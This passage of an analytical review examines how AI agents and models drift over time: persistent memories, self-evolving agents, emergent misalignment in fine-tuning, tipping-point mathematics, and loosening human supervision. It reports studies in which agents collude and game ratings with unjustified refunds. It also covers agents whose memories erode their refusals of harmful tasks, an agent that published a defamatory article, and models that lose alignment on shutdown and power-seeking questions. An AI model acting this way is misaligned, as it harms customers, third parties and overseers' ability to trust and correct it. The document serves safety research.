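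| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The edited style rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell back only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was therefore:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.65 for preference for action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. On every measure, most of the change outlasted its apparent cause, an effect called hysteresis.

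This result supports the ratchet but not the claim about small updates. The edit raised the style score to its maximum before the agent had stored any memories. Behaviour changed in one step, and Tallam did not measure how it developed as memories accumulated.

The content of the memories is a bigger problem. One message asked the agent to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to this team than completeness. An agent that still favours speed after someone restores its description may simply be doing what its users asked. A fairer test would send the same five messages to an agent that kept the original description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect.

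Tallam calls the result preliminary. It comes from five tasks on one model family, scored by an AI judge from the same family. A follow-up pilot tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. Instead of using a judge, it measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. The memories in the pilot were 50 general questions and answers about software.

GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.149 away from the original ones with the original description restored and the memories kept, and 0.153 away with the edited description and no memories. For Claude, the figures were 0.145 and 0.130. So adding 50 unrelated memories moved the answers about as far as rewriting the agent's character did. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change to the context. The pilot also lacks a null test, because Tallam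 compared each original answer with itself instead of with a second answer from the same set-up.

### A claimed tipping point in tool use

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They claim that an agent that learns from its own rewards can go through a phase transition, a sudden change after which recent rewards, rather than training, govern its behaviour.

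The first experiment used mathematics problems that an agent could solve with or without a coding tool. The agent lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. It earned 1.2 units for a correct answer on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem or 42 on a simple one.

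Han and colleagues gave each agent between zero and five simple problems, kept its record of choices and rewards in the prompt, and then tested it on hard problems. They compared GPT-4.1-mini, a small Qwen3 model, and two versions of the Qwen3 model trained to use the tool. They trained the DPO version on pairs of better and worse answers, and the GRPO version with a reward of one point for a correct answer and half a point for using the tool. The table shows how often each model used the tool on hard problems.

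| Simple problems seen | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3, untrained | Qwen3, DPO | Qwen3, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

The GRPO model's tool use fell by 15.9 points, then by 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1. If it had lost 21% of its current level with every simple problem, its tool use would have been 57.3, 45.0, 35.4, 27.8, 21.9 and 17.2, which is within four points of every measurement. The decline slows down, whereas a self-reinforcing transition should begin with little change and then speed up.

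The DPO model comes closer to that pattern. Its tool use barely changed after one problem and then fell by 13.4 points, but it kept falling afterwards. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell by 10.8 points after one problem and then stayed roughly level. Han and colleagues write that the Qwen3 models dropped most sharply between the second and third problems, but in their own table none of them did.

Small differences between these steps mean little, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, on which chance alone would move a score by about four points. The table also can't rule out sudden changes on individual problems, because an average can hide them, as it did with the ten refund agents. Han and colleagues could check this by counting, for each problem, how often the model's result changes and whether it changes back.

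Accuracy fell less than tool use did. The GRPO model used the tool 70% less often, while its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. After five simple problems, both trained models did slightly worse than the untrained one.

### Collusion among eight agents

Han and colleagues' other main experiment uses a threshold. Eight agents each choose whether to collude. If enough do, every colluder's capital grows by 20%; otherwise, it shrinks by 20%. Agents that stay out keep what they have. All eight then see everyone's choices and the results. They play three rounds.

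An agent gains on average by colluding if the chance of reaching the required number is above 50%. That chance depends on how likely the other seven agents are to join. The third column below gives the rate at which the others must join for an agent to break even by joining, assuming that they decide independently. The last column shows what Han and colleagues observed.

| Colluders required | Others who must join | Break-even rate among the others | Collusion over three rounds |
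|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 64% | Fell |
| 8 | 7 of 7 | 91% | Fell |

Early success encouraged more agents to join when collusion was easy, but early failure discouraged them when it was hard, and collusion then often dropped almost to zero by the last round. Training against collusion lowered the initial rate of collusion. With four colluders required, Qwen3 colluded 76.8% of the time without this training, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO.

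The GRPO figure is almost exactly the break-even rate, so luck in the first round could decide the outcome. In one published game with that model, five of the eight agents colluded at first, then seven, then all eight. If each agent had colluded independently 35.7% of the time, only about 31% of games would have had at least four colluders in the first round. The percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, which would mean only seven games of eight agents each.

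The game is good evidence that agents copy what has worked for others. Its tipping point came from the payoff rule, so it doesn't show that deployed agents have one. The shop's refund agents, for instance, serve different customers, and one agent's wrong refund goes through regardless of what the others do. A bad habit could still spread among them if they shared a memory, but no fixed number of agents would have to adopt it first.

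A bargaining test without such a payoff threshold gave results that varied by model. Eight agents in two camps negotiated a value for six rounds, with one camp pushing it up and the other down. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its camp's direction, even if it proposed no change. The untrained Qwen3 model's violations rose mostly after the first round, while the GPT models' violations often began to rise faster around the third. The DPO version had few violations throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that current training methods offer little protection.

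In their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research found that unsanctioned conduct had spread among OpenAI agents in July 2026. This happened during an evaluation, not in deployment.

### One rewarded refund

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise without an attacker while an agent improves itself. It reports both gradual and sudden examples, depending on which part of the agent changed.

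Shao and colleagues observed a sudden change in a customer-service agent that they simulated for 100 rounds. The agent ran on a Qwen2.5 model and stored its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

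This fits the prediction from punctuated equilibrium that an outside event triggers a large change. But the event was one satisfied customer, which a change log would not normally record. The explanation also comes from reading the logs afterwards. Deleting that memory and rerunning the later rounds would show whether it caused the collapse.

Shao and colleagues also measured a more gradual decline in safety in two Qwen2.5 models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. The decline took place over 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. The published trend lines are smoothed, which can make a small jump look like a slope, so they are better evidence of the decline's direction than of its exact shape. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss in one such model, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

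A tool that an agent writes for one task may not cause harm until a later one. In each of 25 tests, an agent first had a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, for which it could write a tool. It then had a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A faulty tool can work without errors for months, so monitoring its error rate won't reveal the fault before the first dangerous file arrives.

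### Why harmless memories can make an agent less safe

An agent's memories can make it less safe even if they contain no harmful examples. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its experience of ordinary software repairs over three rounds. With these summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. When they told it to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

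In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of 100 harmful browser tasks without memories and 51% with them. When they replaced the memories with equally long additional instructions, it carried out 38%, so the longer context did not cause the increase. After reading through the failures, they concluded that the memories mostly taught the agents how to get things done and rarely when to refuse.

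In the household tests, the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out rose sharply at first and then levelled off. This may be because the memory system retrieves only three memories at each step, however many it has stored. Once an agent has a few memories, every prompt is already filled with examples of completing tasks, and further experience only changes which three appear. Consistent with this, agents that retrieved seven or nine memories at a time behaved less safely than those that retrieved one or three.

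Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent for more than 800 steps and report that it steadily kept getting less safe, with its rate of unsafe behaviour rising from about 52% to 55%. With 657 test cases, chance can easily move a score by two points, so this is weak evidence of slow change after the early rise.

Adding memories of refusals to harmful requests limited the damage, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks. If the shop saved only its agent's successful refunds, it could expect the agent to grant refunds more freely. Saving many refusals as well might lead the agent to turn honest customers away.

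### Notes that fade or get in each other's way

An agent can also get worse because its notes no longer give it the information it needs. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. The table shows results for four of them with GPT-6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | Facts gone from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
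|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the full record | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Agent keeps its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summarises past sessions | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Repeatedly merges and rewrites notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

When a memory system keeps everything, similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one. An agent that serves many customers might then find the wrong person's address. In tests with GPT-4o mini, accuracy generally fell over the sessions, at a rate that depended on the memory system. The agents rarely said that they didn't know and increasingly gave somebody else's details, so a shop that counted only "I don't know" answers would miss the decline.

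Replacing the model can speed up the loss of stored facts. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues changed the model that maintains the memory. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over repeatedly rewritten notes from the older Haiku 4.5, the share of facts still stored at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than in an otherwise identical run without the change. Systems that keep the full record lost nothing. The switch is immediate, but the facts may disappear over the following sessions as the new model rewrites the old notes, so a team that tested the new model only on the day of the switch could miss most of the loss.

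Instructions an agent writes for itself compete in a similar way. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tracked a method that rewrites an agent's instructions as the agent works through blocks of tasks. Rules written during a block of database questions made up 100% of the instructions at task 50, 75.2% at task 100 and 40.2% at task 150. The agent's advantage on those questions shrank from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then became a 2-point disadvantage. Three measurements are too few to show whether the advantage fell steadily or dropped at the start of each new block.

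### Persistent agents in real use

Records from real use are scarce, and the largest cover files that people maintain for coding agents. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), one earlier study found that most instruction files for the Cursor coding tool never changed after developers introduced them, and that the updates were generally small. Another found that instruction files for Claude tend to accumulate rules. Both findings concern the text of the instructions, but a small edit can have a large effect on behavior, as it did with Grok.

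*Springdrift* (2026) describes a single persistent agent that ran for 23 days and kept records that let its operator reconstruct past decisions. The paper calls its evidence limited, and one agent over three weeks can hardly show how such agents usually change.

In the best-known incident, in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after Matplotlib rejected the agent's code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the anonymous operator called the agent project a "social experiment" and had switched between several AI models. The agent's behaviour could therefore have come from its files, from a change of model or from how one model interpreted notes that another had written. Telling these apart would require a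 dated copy of the files and the name of the model for every session.

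## How slow hidden change becomes sudden visible change

A slow underlying change can make an agent's behaviour change suddenly. The shop's notes, for example, grew steadily until they overflowed, and wrong refunds jumped in a single week. Kaplan similarly found that a language model's answers stayed almost the same while measurements of its internal state changed steadily.

### Answers that held steady up to 75% harmful data

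Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Each question had both a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, so Kaplan could vary the share of harmful answers and keep everything else the same. Kaplan trained a separate model for each share. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly.

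Most of the test questions were unrelated to medicine. In 30 of them, each asked in six wordings, the model could gain resources, access or influence that its task didn't need, and declining counted as the aligned answer. Another 30 tested whether the model would accept a shutdown or a modification, and 35 were plainly harmful requests. A separate model labelled the answers, and when it relabelled 600 of them, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

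The table covers the questions about extra resources and influence. It shows the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. The last column gives an internal reading as a percentage of its final shift.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
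| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected by training data that was 75% harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave fewer aligned answers at every step. On new medical questions, the model trained on this data gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% of the time without it.

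The internal reading comes from a method in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The method measures how far a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, have moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. In Qwen, the reading and the answers without reasoning had both made 71% of their final shift when 75% of the data was harmful. In Llama, the two agree less closely than Kaplan suggests, since the reading had made 94% of its shift at that point and the answers only 61%. Harmless training can also move the reading. In Qwen, correct advice alone caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content, without making the answers less aligned.

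The flat part of the reasoning-on curve is unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan trained a second 75% model from a different random starting point and again found little change. The first model's true change was probably within 3 points of zero. The reasoning-on models ran on different servers, whose readings can differ by about 3 points, but the 8.7-point drop at 90% is larger than that. The exact point where the drop begins is less certain, because Kaplan trained only one model each at 90%, 95% and 99%.

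A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a further test on the 75% model, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it. Meaningless filler in place of reasoning also seemed to hide part of the change. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one in under 2% of replies, so that doesn't explain the smaller drop. The training may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning, since the training examples contained none. Or reasoning may give the model's original safety training another chance to take effect.

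The late drop doesn't require a jump inside the model. If reasoning can offset a shift of up to 30 points and no more, the results without reasoning predict drops of 0, 0, 0.4, 6.1 and 12.9 points with reasoning. Kaplan measured 0.0, 0.9, 1.2, 8.7 and 12.1. The 30-point limit was fitted to these same results, so the match doesn't test the idea, but it does show that a steady hidden change and a fixed limit could produce the whole pattern. The visible change started late but wasn't especially steep. Between 75% and 90% harmful data, aligned answers fell by about half a point for each extra point of harmful data, hardly faster than the average rate without reasoning.

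Kaplan induced all of this drift deliberately, in two small models, and did not test any provider's updates. The columns also compare separate models, not one model over time. Still, the results suggest how a company could be surprised. Suppose it retrains a model every month on conversations containing more and more bad advice, and always tests it with reasoning on. The scores stay flat. Then someone switches reasoning off to save money, and the share of aligned answers falls by 30 points that day. Anyone reading the change log would blame the new setting, although the harm had built up over months of training.

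### A system that tips

In Kaplan's experiment the visible answers may have crossed a limit while the hidden state moved smoothly. In other systems the hidden state itself can jump. The standard example is a single equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and r is an outside pressure. For example, x could be how lenient the shop's refund agent is, with negative values meaning strict, and r could be pressure from customers. The term x makes the agent's current tendency reinforce itself, as might happen if the agent kept copying past decisions from its notes. The term −x³ stops that tendency from going to extremes. Nobody has fitted this equation to a real agent.

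The system rests where dx/dt is zero, so r = x³ − x. With no pressure, it can rest at −1 or 1. It can also balance at 0, but any small push moves it away. Suppose the agent starts at −1 and the pressure rises very slowly. The strict resting state rises gradually to −0.88 when r is 0.2 and −0.71 when r is 0.35.

On the strict side, x³ − x peaks at 0.385, when x = −0.58. Once r passes that value, no strict resting state exists, and x climbs to the lenient one at about 1.15. The agent moves by 0.42 during the whole slow build-up, then by 1.73 while the pressure stays almost constant.

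Removing the pressure doesn't undo the jump. When r returns to 0, the agent settles at 1, not −1, and it becomes strict again only when r falls below −0.385. Between those two values of r, its state depends on its history. This is hysteresis, which *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) defines as the need to go back past the original threshold to recover the earlier state. Mathematicians call the point where the resting state disappears a fold bifurcation.

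A reporting threshold is a much simpler way for gradual change to look sudden. Suppose the agent's leniency rises smoothly and the shop's software sends an alert whenever it exceeds a set level. The alert appears suddenly even though nothing in the agent changes abruptly, and it stops as soon as leniency falls below the same level. A score that counts only perfectly completed tasks can create a similar illusion. Kaplan's reasoning model looks more like a threshold case than a fold, because its internal readings rose without an obvious jump.

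A system can tip in this way only if its present state affects its later state. A frozen model that starts every conversation with an empty context lacks this feedback. The equation more plausibly describes long sessions, agents that keep notes, models that train on their own output, and the people who work with these systems.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) locates two folds in an artificial feedback loop built from a language model, at values of 0.072793 and 0.072992 for one of the loop's settings. Between these values, the loop can settle into either of two repeating cycles. The range is extremely narrow, though, and the loop is very different from a business agent that reads emails.

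### Sudden transitions during fine-tuning

Much of the debate about sudden changes in language models concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, develops broadly harmful behaviour. Edward Turner and colleagues studied this in 2025 with deliberately simple training and, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

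Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a Qwen2.5 model of 14 billion weights and 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. They looked for sharp turns in the path that the model's weights follow during fine-tuning, and found one near step 200 of the first round of training. It did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and no such turn appeared in later rounds. However, the scores they cite for this comparison come from runs that trained many more weights than the runs in which they saw the turn, which weakens the evidence against a link.

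Arnold and Lörch (2025) sorted the changes during such training by type. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarises their results: alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A model could therefore change a great deal before a safety test detected anything.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment comes late. They trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed as aligned as a control model until step 8, by which time it had learned 93% of the coding task, and then its alignment fell sharply. But they counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant decline, so they could have missed a small earlier decline. The timing also varied between runs. Qwen3-235B was last safe at step 24 in one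 run and at step 12 in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only models of the 12 that became misaligned in both runs.

If something inside a model changes abruptly, internal measurements should change along with its behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues recorded both every ten training steps in 24 runs that led to misalignment. Their monitor predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the model's activations and raises an alarm when the prediction passes 6%. The alarm came before the actual rate passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. This is useful for detection, but it isn't evidence that activations and behaviour changed abruptly together. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate, so a perfect monitor would normally raise its alarm at the same checkpoint even if the change were gradual.

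OpenAI researchers found an internal change in GPT-4o at a share of bad training data too low to produce misaligned answers in tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they trained the model on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. At 5%, tests found no misaligned answers, but an internal feature that the researchers call a "toxic persona" was already substantially more active.

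These findings conflict less than they seem to. A feature can become more active before any of the 44 test prompts in the OpenAI study draws a harmful answer, and an alarm set at 6% isn't designed to detect such an early stage. The OpenAI study also compared separately trained models, as Kaplan did, whereas Nghiem and colleagues followed each model through its training. Together, the results are consistent with a hidden change that starts early and becomes visible later, but none shows that the hidden change is abrupt.

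Some reports of sharp transitions are based on very few measurements. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on number sequences generated by a sycophantic model. They report a "sharp phase transition" at about 250 sequences, where the rate of sycophantic answers reached about 94%. The next smaller amount they tested was 100 sequences, so the rate could have risen smoothly between the two. Testing 125, 150, 175 and 200 sequences would have shown the shape of the rise.

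An apparent threshold can also disappear with more data. Pilot results in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, suggested a threshold, but in the full dataset a straight line fitted about as well as one with a bend. *Alignment Backfire* concludes that the response is gradual, although the similar fits don't rule out a threshold.

### Early-warning signals

A system approaching a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which may serve as a warning. In the refund example, suppose an unusually persuasive customer makes the agent slightly more lenient than it is at rest. The deviation fades at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 at x = −1 and falls to zero at the fold. Slower recovery also makes the system fluctuate more, because the effect of one disturbance hasn't faded when the next arrives. With steady small disturbances, the variance of the fluctuations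 (their average squared size) is inversely proportional to the recovery rate.

| Pressure r | Strict resting state | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with r = 0 | Push needed to tip the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.53 | 3.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.11 |

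Successive readings also become more alike. The correlation between readings one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 in the first row to 0.83 in the last. Researchers call the whole effect critical slowing down. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that a system's response to noise gives a warning because it reflects how stable the underlying resting state is.

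Slower recovery from disturbances can warn of a tipping point, but much of the slowing comes late. The formula in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) implies that near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. A system three-quarters of the way to the fold still recovers about half as fast as it did at the start, so about half of the slowing happens in the last quarter.

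In the best-known field test of warning signals, described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Signals appeared more than a year before the food web completed its transition, but after the transition had begun, so they warned of its completion more than its start. By contrast, *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) found no evidence of such signals before seizures. It also cites research in which they falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice.

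Warnings can fail because not every sudden change involves a slow approach to a fold. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) describes a classification that also includes tipping caused by noise and by the speed of change. Noise can tip a system before it reaches the fold. In the table, a single push of 0.45 tips the system when r is 0.30, even though the recovery rate is still 0.86. A provider's overnight swap of models also gives no such warning.

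*Tipping points in open systems* (2011) gives an example in which only speed matters:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ is an outside condition that rises at a constant speed, and μ is a fixed positive number. For every fixed value of λ the system has a stable resting state, so no level of λ is dangerous in itself. But if λ rises at a speed greater than μ, x grows without limit. With μ = 1, x stays bounded at a speed of 0.9 if the system starts close enough to its resting state, but at 1.1 it grows without limit from any starting point. Similarly, a shop might cope with any number of new refund rules if they came slowly enough for staff to correct the agent's notes between changes.

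Ordinary test scores can also cause false alarms, because the variance of a yes-or-no result depends on its average. If an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 80%, the variance of a single result more than triples, from 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even if the decline is smooth and the agent has no tipping point. The shop would have to subtract this expected rise before treating extra variance as a warning.

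No published work seems to show slower recovery or rising variance before a sudden change in a deployed AI system. The nearest results come from laboratories. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found that generated text took longer to settle into a stable pattern at intermediate temperatures, but it varied only that sampling setting and did not forecast a failure.

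*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether detectors that read a model's internal state as it writes can predict when the text will get stuck in a loop. On the Apertus and Llama models, the detectors gave a warning before most loops. On Mistral, they detected 99% of the failures, but mostly after the loop had begun. The detectors had learned the signs of failure in a particular model, so the results don't test the general theory of slower recovery.

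The shop could try a direct test if its agent keeps notes, though the test would be pointless for a frozen model without memory. Once a month, it could give a copy of the agent five messages that argue for generous refunds, then count how many ordinary conversations pass before the copy's refund rate returns to normal. If the count rose from 10 in January to 15 in February and 40 in March, the shop would have reason to inspect the notes.

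### Distinguishing a tipping point from a steep response

A steep but continuous response can look just like a jump on a chart with widely spaced points. The two differ in the values between those points and in how the system responds when the underlying change is reversed.

| | Reporting threshold | Steep but continuous response | Tipping point of the fold type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable halfway states | Yes, inside the system | Yes, in behaviour as well | No |
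| Reversing the cause | Undoes the change at the same value | Undoes the change at the same value | Undoes the change only at a different value |
| Same conditions, different histories | Same result | Same result | Two different results are possible |

The researcher has to examine individual runs, since an average can hide jumps here as it did for the ten refund agents. The researcher also has to change the pressure slowly, because a system that simply reacts slowly will lag behind the pressure in both directions, and the lag looks like hysteresis. Changing the pressure more slowly shrinks the gap that a lag produces, but in a fold the gap remains however slowly the pressure changes. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, which analyses the equation used above for the refund agent, gives the area between the two paths as 3/2 in the limit of infinitely slow change.

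*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) looked for such an effect of history in models trained with DPO, varying a setting that controls how strongly they follow the pairs of better and worse answers. Some models trained for 200 steps at a setting of 0.01. Others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five pairs of runs, the average score on logic questions was +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01 and −0.12 for those trained at 0.02 first. A positive score means the model favours correct answers.

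The detour also involved twice as much training, so the extra steps could explain the difference without any hysteresis. A comparison with 400 steps at 0.01 would have been fairer. Pollanen also reports a sharp change in Mistral-7B's logic scores within a narrow range of settings, while a Qwen model changed smoothly. But one Mistral setting averaged +0.29 over five runs and scored +0.04 in the main series, so small movements in that series are hard to interpret. The logic score is also based on only three questions.

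Rao and colleagues found that a change in their model seemed impossible to reverse with training only because the safe and risky answers in the data differed in length. After about 40 examples of safe financial advice, their misaligned model became aligned again, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers used answers of similar length, they could misalign the model again.

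Other researchers have also found it easy to reverse such training. About 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that Wang and colleagues had produced with 6,000 insecure ones. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models returned quickly to their starting level when the training was reversed, however long the original training had lasted. These results are evidence against permanent damage but not against a fold, because training on good examples pushes the model in the opposite direction, and a strong enough push can return even a system that has tipped.

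A better test would bring two models to the same conditions from opposite starting points. For example, a researcher could take Kaplan's model trained only on correct advice and the one trained only on harmful advice, then continue training both on an equal mixture of the two. If their answers converged, the response would be continuous. If their answers remained different however long the training lasted, the outcome would depend on history, as it does in the fold.

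The shop can do the same with two copies of its agent, one with notes from a strict month and one with notes from a lenient month. It would give both copies the same requests for several weeks while each keeps updating its own notes. If their refund rates converge, the agent's bad habits fade by themselves once conditions return to normal. If the rates stay different, the shop will have to restore the old notes as well as the old conditions.

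## How the people supervising a system change over time

Staff who check an agent's work can become less careful over time, and restoring the agent's old notes does not reverse this. Suppose a shop manager at first reads the whole conversation before approving a large refund, but after a year of good decisions by the agent approves each one at a glance. More mistakes would get through, and tests of the agent alone would not detect them.

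Since the 1970s, researchers who study industrial accidents have described how supervision can slowly loosen. Their best-known theories differ on what changes and why nobody stops it, but in all of them a long build-up ends in a sudden accident.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters and looked for what they had in common. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, found similar causes in all three, including rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders and a tendency to play down danger. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, lists the stages of the sequence he proposed:

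1. People share beliefs about the hazards they face and take matching precautions.
2. During an incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate unnoticed.
3. A precipitating event exposes a gap in defences that people had thought secure.
4. The disaster begins immediately.
5. Rescuers respond, and people make a first, hurried adjustment to their beliefs.
6. An inquiry reports, and society revises its beliefs and precautions.

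Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs during incubation. In the shop, a visible problem with the agent's tone might distract staff from its refunds for months. They might dismiss a complaint because the customer doesn't know how the system works. The written rules might describe an older version of the agent, so nobody notices when people break them. And staff might see that something is wrong but be reluctant to imagine the worst.

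This is a stage model in the strict sense, because the order is fixed. Like Tuckman's model of groups, it does not specify how long each stage lasts. Only the disaster marks the end of the incubation period, so a company with a growing number of unexplained anomalies can't tell from the model whether it is in this second stage or having an ordinary year.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had let hot gas through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the decisions that led to the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to treat departures from a standard as acceptable.

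O-rings came back damaged from an early space shuttle flight, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers ran tests, thought they understood the cause and accepted the damage. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When the damage recurred, a second O-ring held each time, and Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping to redesign the joint. Vaughan says in the same film that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Engineers warned about the cold weather on the eve of Challenger's last launch, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers.

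At each step, people compared the new damage with the damage they had last accepted instead of with the original design. The shop would make the same mistake if it kept resetting the normal score in its cumulative-sum detector. Suppose its staff must check every refund above $50. In a busy December they let refunds of up to $100 through unchecked, nobody complains, and $100 becomes the new limit. If they double the limit three more times in the same way, it reaches $800, even though each decision only doubled a limit that seemed to work.

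Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she had expected to find misconduct, because the Presidential Commission on the accident reported that managers had broken NASA's rules. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the supposed violations she was studying had followed the rules completely. An auditor checking compliance would likewise find no violations at a company that had changed its rules to match what people already do.

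### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen attributed the same kind of drift to ordinary pressures at work. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes an organisation as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and an accident can happen if it crosses the third.

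People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules. They learn which variations save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Both pressures move the organisation away from overwork and bankruptcy, and therefore towards the boundary of safe operation. A safety campaign counteracts these pressures only while it continues.

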